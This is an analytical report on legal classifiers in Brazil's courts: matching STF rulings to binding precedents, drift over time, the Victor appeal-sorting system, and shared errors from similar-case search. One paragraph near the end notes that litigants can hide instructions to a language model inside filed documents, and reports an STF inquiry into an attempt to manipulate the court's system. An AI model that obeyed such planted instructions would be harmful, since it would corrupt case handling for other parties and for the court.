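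Longformer did better on precedent 17. It found a peak in 1996 that the other classifiers missed. The researchers read the rulings in that peak and confirmed that all were correct matches. The rulings concerned interest on debts that the 1988 constitution let public bodies pay in instalments, under a transitional provision called Article 33. The keyword search used the Portuguese terms for "court-ordered debt" and "late-payment interest". It found 120 of these rulings but missed many others that mentioned only the debts and Article 33.

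This is good evidence that a neural model can recognise a legal subject without the expected words. Longformer and the SVM had the same F1 score for precedent 17 in the labelled test, so this difference between them did not show up there. But a neural model won't necessarily recognise the subject. The LSTM had a separate peak for this precedent in 1998, and only ten of the 221 rulings it matched between 1997 and 1999 contained the word for a court-ordered debt. The 221 rulings were very short procedural rejections, averaging 91 words or word pieces, and the researchers suspect that the LSTM was responding to their length.

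No method was best for every precedent. The researchers used the random forest for recent rulings on precedent 37, Longformer and keywords for precedent 17, and every method except the random forest for precedent 26. They chose these after reading the results, which a court could not do if it needed a working classifier from the first day.

### Change over time

The law can change after a classifier is trained. Jaccoud, Oliveira and Tinarrage, who used a trained model to find STF rulings on Precedent 26, explain that a statute once required a psychological examination before a prisoner could move to a more open regime. The precedent was meant to fill the gap left by the statute's repeal. According to OAB SP, the bar association of São Paulo, it let judges decide whether to order the examination. *A urgência da declaração de inconstitucionalidade da exigência indiscriminada do exame criminológico*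 (2025), an editorial from IBCCRIM, a Brazilian institute of criminal law, reports that Law 14.843 of April 2024 made the examination compulsory again and argues that the new requirement is unconstitutional.

A model trained on rulings up to 2018 would probably still match a new dispute about the examination to precedent 26, since the words are the same. The match could be right about the subject but lead to an outdated answer, because a judge must now start with the 2024 law. The judge may also have to start with whether that law applies retroactively, a question that TJSP, São Paulo's state court, lists as the STF's Theme 1408.

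A court has most reason to look for affected cases just after it issues a precedent, but the precedent has no citations yet, so a classifier cannot be trained on them.

Changes in legal language can make a classifier perform worse even when the task stays the same. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained four transformers to read the facts of Ukrainian civil and commercial cases and predict whether the court granted the claim fully, partly or not at all. Models trained on decisions from 2008–2013 lost 11 to 27 points of macro-F1 on decisions from 2022–2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The largest drop was from 68 to 41.

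Part of that loss occurred because the newer cases were harder. The same type of model scored only 59 on them even when Ovcharov trained it on decisions from that period, so outdated training accounts for about 18 of the 27 points. Classifiers in Brazil could also get worse over time, but the size of the drop may differ, because war changed Ukrainian law unusually fast and predicting an outcome differs from matching a precedent. Retraining the two general-purpose models on each later period in turn raised their scores on the newest cases by 16.5 to 19 points without harming their performance on the oldest.

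Models trained on recent decisions did much better on old ones than models trained on old decisions did on recent ones. Ovcharov suggests that new law mostly adds to existing law, so recent decisions still contain the older vocabulary. This is mildly encouraging for Tinarrage and colleagues, who were searching for rulings older than the precedents, but searching backwards can also fail, as it did with their random forest. A court that sorts new appeals always has the harder task, because it must apply a model trained on past decisions to later cases.

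Keyword methods also become less accurate over time. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) examined programs that find the relevant statute for Ukrainian cases. BM25, a keyword method, lost 31% of its score, compared with 21% for a system based on which statutes courts cite together. The study estimates that even the citation-based system needs retraining within three or four years.

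Counting cases with a classifier can also understate change, even when its error rates are steady. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) explains that when the error rates are the same in two groups of texts, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Suppose the share of criminal rulings about handcuffs rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.3% would flag 0.39% of rulings and then 0.75%, so a fivefold increase would look like a doubling. If the error rates differ between years, as they did when the Lava Jato decisions arrived, the counts can also show an increase that never happened.

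### What lawyers can establish by reading a sample

Tinarrage and colleagues read rulings with help from law specialists and students, mostly to explain particular peaks. This is a good way to find systematic mistakes, but it does not give a precision figure for the full collection, because the rulings in a peak are not typical of the rest.

A random sample of a classifier's matches would give an estimate of its precision. Suppose lawyers read 200 matches and find that 170 are right. Precision is then about 85%, with a margin of error of five percentage points either way. At five minutes a ruling, the reading takes about 17 hours. A much smaller sample is enough to expose a very bad classifier. Of 20 random matches from the LSTM for precedent 11, which is about handcuffs, fewer than one on average would mention them.

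Missed matches are harder to estimate because they are rare among the rulings that the classifier rejected. If lawyers read a random sample of 1,000 of these rulings and find no missed matches, their true share could still be as high as 0.3%. In a collection of this size, that would be about 1,900 rulings, more than twice the number that cite precedent 11.

Lawyers can find more missed matches with the same effort by concentrating on rulings that scored just below the threshold. If 5,000 rulings fall in this band and 20 of a random 200 are true matches, the band contains roughly 500 missed matches, give or take 200. Lawyers still need to check a smaller sample of the lowest-scoring rulings, because a classifier that depends on one word may give a very low score to a case that describes the same dispute differently. They should also group near-identical rulings before sampling, or one copied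 paragraph may dominate the result.

The readers also need a precise question. The April 2017 decisions touch on the rights of the defence, so a lawyer asked whether they relate to precedent 14 might say yes, while one asked whether the precedent governs them would say no. Two lawyers should answer separately, without seeing the classifier's score or any highlighted passages, so that their disagreements show how uncertain the answer is. Some disagreements will remain because, for example, a lawyer who thinks a constitutional amendment superseded precedent 17 will not say it governs a 2016 case, whatever the text contains.

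The rulings that lawyers reject are the ordinary negative examples that the original training data lacked. Developers can add them and retrain the classifier, but they then need a fresh sample to measure the result. They also need a fresh sample when the law changes, since the classifier's precision for precedent 26 before April 2024 is a poor guide to its precision on cases that judges decide under the new law.

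## What traced rulings show about whether binding precedents settle disputes

Tinarrage and colleagues accepted these errors because they wanted to find out whether a binding precedent reduces the number of disputes on its subject that reach the STF, which a text search cannot show. Congress introduced the súmulas partly to spare the court repetitive cases, but few researchers had checked whether they do.

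### Why citation counts are not enough

Researchers usually measure a precedent's *authority* by its citations. They build a network that links each ruling to the earlier rulings it cites, then count the citations each ruling receives. Fowler and Jeon did this for the United States Supreme Court in 2008 and found that citations of an important ruling tend to rise to a peak and then fall exponentially. Correia and others found similar curves at the STF in 2019, although the shape depended strongly on the area of law.

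The measure has known faults. Researchers found that some "symbolic" cases had low scores even though the Court of Justice of the European Union's own legal experts had listed them among the court's most important precedents. At the STF, procedural citations inflate the count, which also omits indirect citations.

A low citation count can mean that a binding precedent settled a dispute and people stopped litigating it, or that the precedent was irrelevant. Citation counts also can't be used to compare the periods before and after a precedent's publication, because the count starts at zero on the day of publication and can only rise at first.

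Matching earlier rulings to a precedent by subject makes it possible to compare how common the subject was before and after the precedent. If a classifier finds 300 rulings on the subject in the year before the precedent and 100 in a typical year afterwards, the subject has become less common at the STF, even though citations of the precedent have risen from 0 to perhaps 90.

Tinarrage and colleagues expected that, if a precedent succeeded, cases on its subject would peak just before its publication, while courts still disagreed, and then decline steadily to a low, stable level. None of the five precedents they studied followed this pattern. Citations of all five were growing towards 2018, when the data end. Where they found a large earlier peak, it had subsided before the STF issued the precedent.

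### What happened to the five precedents

The STF issued precedent 11, on handcuffs, in August 2008, days after a case in which the defence objected that a jury would think worse of a handcuffed defendant. The case had set off a public debate about the display of suspects in the media. The classifiers, apart from the faulty LSTM, found almost no earlier rulings on handcuffs. About a fifth of the collection's criminal rulings date from before 2008, so if handcuffs had come up as often then as they did later, there should be roughly 200 earlier rulings on them.

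The STF therefore used the precedent to raise an issue, as there was no stream of similar cases to stop. This is hard to reconcile with Article 103-A, which calls for repeated decisions on the matter before a binding precedent is issued. Most of the later cases are reclamações. When the justices considered the use of handcuffs itself, they usually found that the police had justified it adequately.

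Precedent 14 grew out of cases like that of a company owner who learned from a newspaper in 2005 that they were under secret investigation. The owner's lawyers asked for the files, and two courts refused before the STF allowed access. The number of cases fell for a few years after the precedent appeared in 2009, then rose steeply. Some of the cases came from people who were not under investigation. Tinarrage and colleagues link much of the rest to Lava Jato. A 2013 law keeps plea bargains secret, which gave lawyers for accused politicians something new to contest. The researchers suggest comparing the trend with rulings after 2019, because Brazil's anti-corruption policies kept changing.

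The law underlying precedent 17 changed. A public body that loses a lawsuit must enter the debt in its budget and pay by the end of the following year. Under the precedent, this period counts as normal processing time, so no late-payment interest is due. Before 2009, the STF had mostly dealt with related questions. In the mid-1990s, public bodies appealed against paying interest on instalments for expropriated land. Between 2002 and 2005, creditors asked for federal intervention in São Paulo because the state was not paying its debts. Military personnel later objected to receiving 6% interest instead of 12%.

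The main peak in cases had passed by the time the STF issued the precedent, and the constitutional amendment on late interest followed a month later. The STF then struck down parts of that amendment, and uncertainty about the interest rate during the transition caused cases to rise again between 2014 and 2017.

The history of precedent 26 begins in February 2006, when the STF struck down the ban on more open prison regimes for heinous crimes. In *O impacto da Súmula Vinculante 26 na diminuição de demanda similar*, an earlier study from the same project, Chagas, Damian and Tinarrage found a surge of rulings concentrated in March and April of that year. A bill to change the law reached Congress within a month of the decision and became law in 2007. The surge was over well before the STF issued the precedent in December 2009.

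A new wave of complaints, mostly from São Paulo, began in the second half of 2015. They argued that judges had ordered psychological examinations without the "reasoned justification" that the precedent requires. São Paulo's public defenders had opposed the examination since the debate on the precedent. From 2017 the STF increasingly dismissed such complaints on procedural grounds, most often because a reclamação was the wrong instrument. Tinarrage and colleagues suspect that defenders kept filing them as a gamble. The researchers also blame the precedent's vague wording, though they accept that a vague rule leaves judges room for situations nobody foresaw.

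Precedent 37 is the cleanest comparison because only the rule's legal force changed when súmula 339 became binding in 2014. Before then, citations of the súmula had come in waves, each led by a different group. Civil servants in Santa Catarina wanted permanent raises for having temporarily held senior posts. Others wanted the 10.87% that a 2001 law had given workers outside the public service, and still others wanted compensation because the government had not proposed an annual pay review.

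The waves continued after 2014. Besides the Acre teachers, they came from court staff in Rio de Janeiro, municipal employees in the town of Mogi Guaçu, and judges who wanted long-service leave. One dispute continued through both periods. A 2003 law had given every federal public servant a flat raise of R$59.87, and servants argued that they were owed 13.23% of their salaries instead. Their claim led to 30,000 lawsuits in 15 years. In 2017 Justice Gilmar Mendes proposed another binding precedent for the 13.23% claim alone, but the proposal failed.

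### Five explanations

Tinarrage and colleagues draw five explanations from these histories:

| Explanation | How it brings more cases | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| New route to the STF | A losing party can claim that the lower court disregarded the precedent | 11, 14, 26, 37 |
| Resistance | A group of litigants, or the courts of one region, keep contesting the rule | 26, 37 |
| Vague wording | Litigants ask the STF what the precedent requires | 26 |
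| New theme | The precedent raises an issue the STF had hardly considered | 11 |
| Outside events | A scandal or a change in the law creates new disputes | 14, 17 |

The first explanation applies most widely, and the records, which list the type of each case, support it well. But it also makes the growth harder to interpret, because the STF can receive more cases on a subject even as the number of disputes falls. For example, a subject might have 10,000 lawsuits a year, of which 100 reach the STF. After the court issues a binding precedent, many people might give up hopeless claims, reducing the lawsuits to 5,000. But the precedent also lets losing parties file a reclamação, so the number of cases reaching the STF might rise to 200.

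Tinarrage and colleagues define efficiency as a reduction in the similar cases that reach the final stage of appeal. By that standard this precedent would have failed, though a claimant or a trial judge would probably disagree. The growth in STF cases adds to the justices' workload, but it does not show whether the precedent discouraged litigation elsewhere.

The explanations were also proposed after the curves were known. There are five of them, and some precedents receive two or three, so almost any increase would fit at least one. A stronger test would apply them to precedents that did reduce the caseload. If those precedents were just as vague, vagueness would not explain the difference, and the same applies to opening a new route to the STF.

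### What is missing from the STF's records

The researchers could see only disputes that reached the STF, a limit they call survivorship bias. The 13.23% pay claim alone produced 30,000 lawsuits, but only 3,984 of the STF rulings in the collection cite precedent 37 on any subject. Data from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional questions, are available online, but researchers would have to ask most other courts for theirs one by one. To partly make up for the missing data, the researchers interviewed a public defender and a prosecutor from São Paulo about precedent 26.

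The choice of precedents is a more serious limit on the general conclusion. Tinarrage and colleagues picked these five partly because the STF cites them often. A precedent that settled its dispute within a year would have few citations and would not have entered the study. Five of the most-cited precedents out of 58 therefore cannot support the study's suggestion that precedents may increase litigation "possibly in most cases". They show that a binding precedent can fail to reduce the STF's caseload, and some of the reasons why.

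The counts also aren't adjusted for the court's overall growth. The collection has about 31,000 criminal rulings from the 19 years before 2008 and 122,000 from the 11 years after that, or nearly seven times as many per year. A criminal subject that always made up the same share of the court's work would therefore show a sevenfold increase. Chagas and colleagues plotted shares as well as counts for precedent 26, and doing so for all five would have been a simple improvement. Comparing each subject with a similar one on which the STF issued no precedent would be better still.

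### Which findings depend on the classifiers

Some of the main findings would hold even if the classifier were very poor. Text searches show both the growth in citations and the waves of pay claims under súmula 339. A search for the word "handcuffs" confirms that the subject was almost absent before 2008. The surge of 2006 is nearly as well supported, because it also appears in a keyword search and comes directly after a known decision. It would still be visible if a third of those matches were wrong.

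Comparisons of the number of cases before and after a precedent are much less reliable, because the classifiers tend to recognise later rulings better than earlier ones. If the STF decided 100 cases a year on a subject both before and after a precedent, and a classifier found 50 a year before it and 90 a year after, the matches would rise by 80% even though the number of cases had stayed the same. This error favours the study's conclusion, so it is a more serious concern than random noise.

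The two studies of precedent 26 show how much can depend on such comparisons. Chagas and colleagues found that, at thresholds below 0.7, the number of matches stayed roughly level after 2009 and rose only after 2014. They concluded that the precedent had worked until 2015. The later study, which used the same collection, counts it as a failure. The curves don't really conflict, but the studies disagree about whether a few years without a rise count as success. Even those years are doubtful evidence that the precedent worked, since the 2007 law had already dealt with much of the problem.

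For precedent 17, the earlier peaks largely disappear if one counts only rulings on the exact question the precedent answered, so whether the STF acted too late depends on how broadly one defines the subject. For precedent 14, the 2017 peak consisted mainly of false matches and cannot support the Lava Jato explanation. That explanation is plausible but unproven, and is based on the complaints the researchers read and the timing of the citations.

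A better classifier might also have separated rulings that apply a precedent from those that only mention it while dismissing a case. Chagas and colleagues tried this for precedent 26, after one researcher sorted 485 citing rulings by hand. Their best models identified the rulings on the merits with about 80% accuracy, compared with 97% or 98% for recognising citing rulings in general. One difficulty was that a justice who dismisses a complaint on procedural grounds often quotes an earlier ruling that did apply the precedent.

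### More cases, or more disagreement?

More rulings on a subject do not necessarily mean more conflicting rulings. If 500 complaints about precedent 37 all fail for the same reason, the STF has decided many cases but applied the law consistently. Measuring consistency requires looking at outcomes, above all at how often the STF finds that a lower court disregarded the precedent.

A lower court may be right not to apply a precedent. Maués, in *O efeito vinculante na jurisprudência do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, studied the reclamações numbered 11,000 to 13,000. Most concerned only three matters, including precedent 10, on the full-bench rule. Maués found that the STF allows lower courts to distinguish its binding decisions and súmulas. A count of cases in which judges did not apply a precedent would therefore include both disobedience and ordinary legal reasoning.

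Andrade (2026), in *Análise crítica sobre a aplicação da Súmula Vinculante 56*, looked at outcomes directly, without a classifier. Precedent 56, from 2016, forbids keeping prisoners in a stricter regime than their sentence allows because the right kind of prison is full. Andrade collected 647 reclamações against courts in the state of São Paulo and sorted them by result:

| Result | Complaints | Share |
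|---|---|---|
| STF found a violation of the precedent | 291 | 45% |
| STF found no violation | 216 | 33% |
| Moot by the time of the decision | 95 | 15% |
| Other | 45 | 7% |

In the successful cases, prisoners had waited an average of 95 days between the order that entitled them to the less strict regime and the STF's decision. Twenty-two of them had waited more than 180 days. When the cases went back to São Paulo, judges almost always just ordered a transfer. They used an STF-approved alternative, such as early release or home detention, in only about 2% of cases. Andrade concludes that the state's judges were deliberately not following the precedent.

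The 291 violations are much better evidence of divergence than a rising curve, because in each one the STF compared a lower court's conduct with the precedent and found that the court had not complied. But they don't give a rate of disobedience, because nobody knows how many prisoners were moved on time and never complained.

Andrade also points out that São Paulo accounts for 44% of the STF's single-justice decisions on such complaints but only 30% of Brazil's prisoners. This may reflect worse compliance, but the state's public defenders filed 62% of the complaints, and a state with less active defenders could have the same problem and send the STF far fewer cases. The timing is also misleading, because nearly half the complaints date from 2020, when the prison authorities restricted transfers because of the pandemic.

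The justices themselves did not apply precedent 56 uniformly. When a judge had ordered a transfer but the prison administration had not carried it out, most justices found a violation, but Alexandre de Moraes and Cármen Lúcia did not. After the rest of the panel outvoted Cármen Lúcia in 2020, she began to follow the majority while recording her disagreement.

No such vote settled how long a prisoner could reasonably be made to wait. Luís Roberto Barroso accepted a limit of 60 days, while Edson Fachin accepted a few days but considered weeks too long. Since a single justice decided nearly all of these complaints, a prisoner who had waited six weeks might win or lose depending on which justice received the case.

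## Sorting appeals by precedent in working courts

Tinarrage and Resck ran their classifiers on rulings that the STF had already issued, so a false match made a count less accurate but didn't affect anyone's case. Victor, which the STF began building with the University of Brasília in late 2017, works on new extraordinary appeals. It suggests which general repercussion theme each appeal falls under, and an appeal can end because of the theme it is assigned.

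### From a scanned file to a suggested theme

The developers' first problem was getting readable text. Junquilho and Maia Filho (2021), in *Inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário*, explain that Brazilian courts use at least six electronic filing systems and that some files are scans of paper. An appeal therefore goes through several steps:

1. Optical character recognition turns page images into text.
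2. A program finds where each document in the file begins and ends.
3. A classifier picks out the five types of document that STF staff rely on to assign a theme: the trial judgment, the appellate judgment, judges' orders, the extraordinary appeal itself, and the further appeal that a party files when a lower court blocks it.
4. Another classifier estimates how likely the appeal is to belong to each theme.
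5. An STF analyst accepts or rejects the suggestion.

The original plan did not include splitting the files, but the STF needed it urgently. For the third step, the team tried a convolutional network and an LSTM that processes text in both directions, according to a list of papers kept by Teófilo de Campos, one of the developers.

For the fourth step, the developers chose the 27 themes that came up most often between April 2017 and April 2019, although their published list has 28. STF staff had already assigned the training appeals to themes, and lawyers on the team reread the appeals to pick out keywords. The theme labels suit the task better than citations do because a person matched each appeal to a theme. The input consists of what the parties and lower courts wrote, so the STF's reasoning cannot leak into it. A lower court's order may already name a theme, which is fair evidence because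 the order is in the file when the appeal arrives, but a classifier that relies on it will repeat the lower court's mistakes.

The training appeals were spread very unevenly across themes. Junquilho and Maia Filho report 22,600 appeals in total, but their counts for each theme add up to only 9,100. They list the themes from most to least frequent, yet the first six counts are all smaller than the seventh, so those six are evidently missing digits. If the total is right, those six themes account for about 15,100 appeals, or two thirds of the collection.

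Some themes are easy to recognise. Theme 951 concerns a single pay adjustment of 47.11% for federal public servants, and appeals about it rarely fit another theme. Theme 339 (the duty of courts to give reasons for their decisions) and Theme 660 (fair-hearing claims that depend on ordinary statutes) are so general that appeals that fit one often fit others too. The developers therefore let Victor match an appeal to several themes.

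### What the theme does to the appeal

Brazil's Civil Procedure Code makes the next step depend on how far the STF has got with the theme:

| State of the theme | What happens to the appeal |
|---|---|
| The STF has held that the question lacks general repercussion | The court refuses it |
| The STF has accepted the question but not answered it | It waits for the answer, usually in the lower court |
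| The STF has fixed a thesis, and the lower court's ruling agrees with it | The court refuses it |
| The STF has fixed a thesis, and the lower court's ruling conflicts with it | The lower court reconsiders its ruling |

Lower courts should apply these rules before sending an appeal to the STF. The STF's presidency, which runs Victor, can refuse appeals that arrive anyway or send them back. Theme 660 belongs in the first row, so a match to it normally ends the appeal.

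The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has its own numbered themes for disputes about federal statutes. In February, it took up the question of whether a trade union may sue over shortfalls in federal education funding, and it suspended appeals on that question in the lower courts and at the STJ (STJ bulletin, 2026). The question is the STJ's Theme 1408, but the STF's Theme 1408 concerns prisoners' psychological examinations, so the court's name is needed to tell which dispute a theme number refers to.

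### Accuracy and time saved

Junquilho and Maia Filho report an F1 score of 0.927 for the selected themes. As in Tinarrage and colleagues' test, every appeal they describe belonged to one of the chosen categories, so the score doesn't cover appeals on the STF's many other themes. Theme numbers have since passed 1,460.

For *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Coelho (2025) sent the STF eleven questions, which its technology department answered in June 2025. The department said that Victor's accuracy varied by theme and was around 90% for the busiest ones. Victor automatically stops making suggestions for themes that seldom come up.

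When asked how it measures accuracy, the department said only that users with legal expertise check the suggestions. If a suggestion counts as right whenever an analyst accepts it, the errors that analysts overlook count as successes. For example, if 850 of 1,000 suggestions are right and analysts reject only 100 of the 150 wrong ones, the recorded accuracy will be 90% instead of 85%.

The evidence on time saved is weaker still. IRCAI's *Victor*, an entry in a UNESCO-backed database that draws on Council of Europe material, reports about five seconds per appeal, but this covers only the program's running time, and an analyst must still check the result. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to find a theme unaided, and Victor is right 90% of the time. If checking a suggestion takes four minutes and the analyst starts again after a wrong one, the average is 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 minutes, half the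 unaided time. If checking takes nine minutes, the average is ten and Victor saves no time. The saving therefore depends largely on how quickly analysts check, which also affects how many errors they catch.

Other claims about Victor's efficiency are expectations rather than measured results. The University of Brasilia's *The Victor AI Project* says Victor will make the process faster and safer but gives no measurements. Junquilho and Maia Filho believe Victor certainly contributed to a rise in the number of themes the STF decided in 2020. They offer no comparison to support this, and it is hard to see how matching appeals to existing themes would help the justices decide new ones. Coelho doubts the gain is real, since the STF now needs technical staff as well as the lawyers who check Victor's suggestions.

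### The systems that have joined Victor

In its answers to Coelho, the STF described Victor as fully deployed and the university as no longer involved. This is the latest direct confirmation that the court uses it, so Victor is probably still running in 2026, but that is not certain. Newer systems mostly do other jobs:

| System | Court | Task |
|---|---|---|
| RAFA | STF | Sorts cases by the United Nations' development goals |
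| VitórIA | STF | Groups similar cases |
| MARIA | STF | Drafts summaries and reports, and makes a first analysis of reclamações |
| Athos | STJ | Looks for repeated questions that could become new themes |
| STJ Logos | STJ | Answers questions about case files and helps draft decisions |

MARIA, launched in December 2024, writes text instead of choosing from a list of themes. *Modelos de linguagem generativa e a prática decisória no STF* (Gonçalves, 2026) describes research by Porto, who had older OpenAI models draft decisions in 15 appeals to the STF. Twelve drafts contained invented material, and only one fully matched the outcome the court had reached. Three repeated the lower court's decision without examining it. Porto did not test MARIA, and current models would probably do much better.

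Language models also give litigants a new way to interfere by hiding instructions to the model in a document. Portal iG's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that the STJ has discussed this risk and that, in September 2026, an STF justice ordered an inquiry into an attempt to manipulate the STF's system.

The STJ has used Athos since 2019, according to the law firm BMA, but still has trouble grouping appeals. The court's January 2026 minutes in *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026) record a plan to extract information from about 30 million documents, partly to improve automatic grouping. Four months later, the same committee was still discussing the need to automate grouping by theme so that identical cases would not go to different justices.

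Another STJ tool, completed in June 2026, deals with appeals that a lower court has blocked. It is meant to identify the lower court's reasons and check whether the party has answered each one. This check affects whether an appeal goes forward, but the tool does not match the appeal to a precedent.

The most specific efficiency figure is for STJ Logos. STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026) reports that staff used it to draft 261,117 decisions between February 2025 and June 2026. Justices' offices that used it for at least a quarter of their drafts made about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024.

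Logos may not have caused that increase. BMA reports that the STJ began bringing in temporary judges to help these offices in October 2024 and extended the scheme twice in 2025, so the extra judges arrived between the two periods that the STJ compared. The court also took on 214 new employees over the two years. A fairer test would compare offices that had similar extra help but used Logos to different degrees. That test would still measure only how many decisions the offices issued, not how many rested on the right precedent.

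### LegalAnalytics and India's research assistant

Victor's suggestions are more useful when analysts can see which passages led to them. *LegalAnalytics*, a study in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, presents a tool that sorts STF appeals by theme and, like LegalVis, uses LIME to highlight the key passages. The tool also shows these passages beside the relevant precedents, so analysts can compare them without searching for either.

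Dozens of legal experts tested the tool, and their feedback was consistently positive. As with LegalVis, positive feedback does not show how often the matches were right. Researchers could assign the wrong themes to some appeals and count how many of these errors analysts caught with and without the highlighting. A highlighted passage might help analysts notice a mismatch, or it might draw their attention away from the paragraph that shows the theme is wrong.

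India is testing a more modest tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, which the National Informatics Centre, a government technology agency, developed to help judges with legal research. The government told parliament on 31 July 2026 that the tool was in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). It does not route cases, so a poor result affects a party only if the judge relies on it. By contrast, a wrong theme at the STF can stop an appeal before any justice has considered it in detail.

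### What a wrong or missed theme costs

A family might appeal for the state to supply cannabis oil for their child with epilepsy. Theme 6, one of Victor's original themes, concerns the state's duty to provide expensive medicines to seriously ill people who cannot afford them. The STF decided it in 2024. In 2026, the court accepted a separate question, Theme 1466, on the court-ordered supply of cannabis products. TRF2 listed that theme as not yet decided.

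A classifier trained on appeals from 2017 to 2019 has no examples of Theme 1466 and would probably suggest Theme 6. If the analyst agrees, a court will apply the Theme 6 thesis and may refuse the appeal, although the family should have been allowed to wait for a ruling on their own question. Conversely, an appeal about an ordinary cancer drug wrongly placed under Theme 1466 would wait for a ruling on cannabis while the patient's illness progressed.

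An appeal can also raise two questions. If the family argue both that the state must supply the oil and that the trial judge refused to hear their expert, Theme 660 may fit the second argument. Refusing the whole appeal on that basis would leave the first unanswered.

When Victor misses a theme, the court handles similar appeals less consistently. One family's appeal waits under Theme 1466 while another's goes to a justice, who may decide it before the STF has settled the question. Coelho warns that the court could admit one appeal and refuse another on the same constitutional question. The appellant whose theme was missed may benefit by getting an individual hearing that others were denied. Themes are most likely to be missed if they are among the rare ones that Victor switches off, unless the analyst finds them unaided.

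Wrongly applying some themes does much more harm than wrongly applying others, so a single threshold for all themes makes little sense. The STF could require a higher score, or a second reader, before applying a theme that ends an appeal, and accept a lower score for one that only delays it. Even a short delay can be serious in a medical case, so the threshold should also depend on the subject of the appeal.

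### How a party can challenge the theme

If a lower court refuses or suspends an extraordinary appeal because of a theme, the party can file an *agravo interno*, an internal appeal to a panel of the same court. A party whose case is suspended can also ask the court to release it by showing that it raises a different question. But when a refusal rests on a theme, the Civil Procedure Code bars the usual appeal against it to the STF. The party can then reach the STF only through a reclamação, after exhausting the other remedies.

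If the STF's presidency refuses the appeal, the party can file an internal appeal within the STF. But the STF has generally treated an order sending a case back as a procedural step that nobody can appeal, so the party must usually raise the mismatch again in the lower court, which may itself have chosen the wrong theme.

The STJ held in August 2025 that a party who unreasonably contests the application of a binding precedent may have to pay a fine, which the code sets at between 1% and 5% of the value of the case. The fine does not apply if the party gives a reasoned argument that the facts differ or that the court should abandon the precedent. A litigant whose case differs from the precedent should therefore avoid the fine, but needs a lawyer who can explain the difference.

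The decision will name the theme, so the party can see what to contest. Nothing in the STF's answers to Coelho suggests that the party would also learn that a program had proposed the theme. Scholars have suggested adding a note to the electronic case file whenever Victor has intervened. Asking the court is too slow, because Coelho waited 27 working days for general answers about the system, and a party normally has 15 working days to file an internal appeal.

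A party can argue that a theme doesn't fit its appeal without knowing who or what chose the theme. Knowing the source would matter more to public defenders and lawyers with many clients. If they saw the same odd match in 40 unrelated appeals and knew that Victor had proposed it each time, they could ask the court to correct the classifier as well as the individual cases.

### Why an analyst may confirm a wrong theme

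The STF's main safeguard is that Victor cannot assign a theme without human supervision. How well this works depends on how much time the supervisors have. The court received 49,783 extraordinary appeals and related appeals in 2020, according to Junquilho and Maia Filho, which is about 200 per working day. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially when they are in a hurry.

General themes make the check harder. An analyst who checks whether Theme 339 fits will often find that it does, because many losing parties complain that the court gave inadequate reasons. It is more useful to check whether the appeal raises anything else, but that requires reading the whole appeal, which takes most of the time Victor was supposed to save.

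An analyst also has little reason to double-check a theme that would make an appeal fail, because almost every appeal fails. When Justice Dias Toffoli became president of the STF in 2018, the court found that 99.4% of appeals against blocked extraordinary appeals left the lower court's decision in place.

Even a careful analyst can only compare the appeal with the thesis as the court wrote it. Coelho cites an example from the legal scholar Fausto Santos de Morais about an STF ruling on animal sacrifice in religions of African origin. Most of the justices had relied on evidence that the animals did not suffer and that worshippers ate the meat. The thesis upholds a law permitting the sacrifices but mentions neither fact. A later case in which the animals did suffer would still fit the thesis, so a classifier could match the two, and an analyst could do the same without noticing that the original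 reasoning did not apply.

The STF told Coelho that it publishes no account of Victor's successes and failures because the system only makes suggestions. There is no published audit, count of wrong themes, or figure for how often parties get a theme overturned. But the court keeps Victor's suggestions, and its senior administration can open the code to auditors. The court could count how often analysts changed a suggested theme, and how often a party later succeeded in changing one that analysts had confirmed. If parties rarely succeeded, it would mean either that the analysts' checks were working well or that the remedies were working badly, and a blind rereading of a random sample would show which.

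## Whether similar-case search makes rulings more consistent

Analysts who sort appeals without software make different mistakes, so identical appeals may end up under different themes and someone may notice the error. If all the analysts confirm suggestions from one program, they will tend to missort identical appeals in the same way, and the errors may be harder to notice. Judges who use the same tool to search for precedents face the same problem, as a simple calculation shows.

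Suppose two judges each decide 100 disputes, and every dispute on one judge's list has an identical twin on the other's. Each dispute has one right outcome and one wrong one. Working alone, each judge errs in 10% of cases, and one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the pairs. Now suppose that both always follow a search tool that leads to the wrong outcome in 10% of cases:

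| | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges working alone | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Judges following one tool | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The judges no longer disagree, but each still gets ten cases wrong. Their rulings are perfectly consistent and no more reliable than before.

### Why shared errors are hard to notice

Without the tool, the two judges issue 20 wrong rulings between them, and 18 of these conflict with the ruling in the twin case. A litigant who loses one of those 18 cases can show an appeal court that someone in the same position won. When the judges follow the tool, 20 litigants are still wronged, but none of them can do this.

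If half of wronged litigants appeal when they can cite a contrary ruling, but only a fifth do when they can't, there would be about nine appeals without the tool (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 9.4) and four with it. A fall in appeals can therefore mean either that judges are making fewer errors or that they are all making the same ones. An appeal court that runs the same search may also find the same wrong precedent and uphold the ruling.

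The result changes if the judges check the tool's output. Suppose each judge independently catches half of the tool's errors and never rejects a correct result. Each judge is wrong in 5% of cases, and they disagree in 5%. They are more reliable but less consistent than judges who follow the tool blindly, so a little disagreement between judges who share a tool is a good sign. If the judges blindly followed two different tools, each independently wrong in 10% of cases, they would again disagree in 18% of cases.

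### China's rules on similar cases

The largest test of similar-case search is in China, where courts concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025 (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*). Chinese law is based on statutes, and some court rules once forbade judges to cite earlier rulings. But since 2011, the Supreme People's Court has published *guiding cases*, decisions that it selects and edits for other courts to follow in similar disputes.

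In July 2020 the court went further and issued its Guiding Opinions on similar-case search, which aim to make rulings more consistent. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) lists four situations in which a judge must search:

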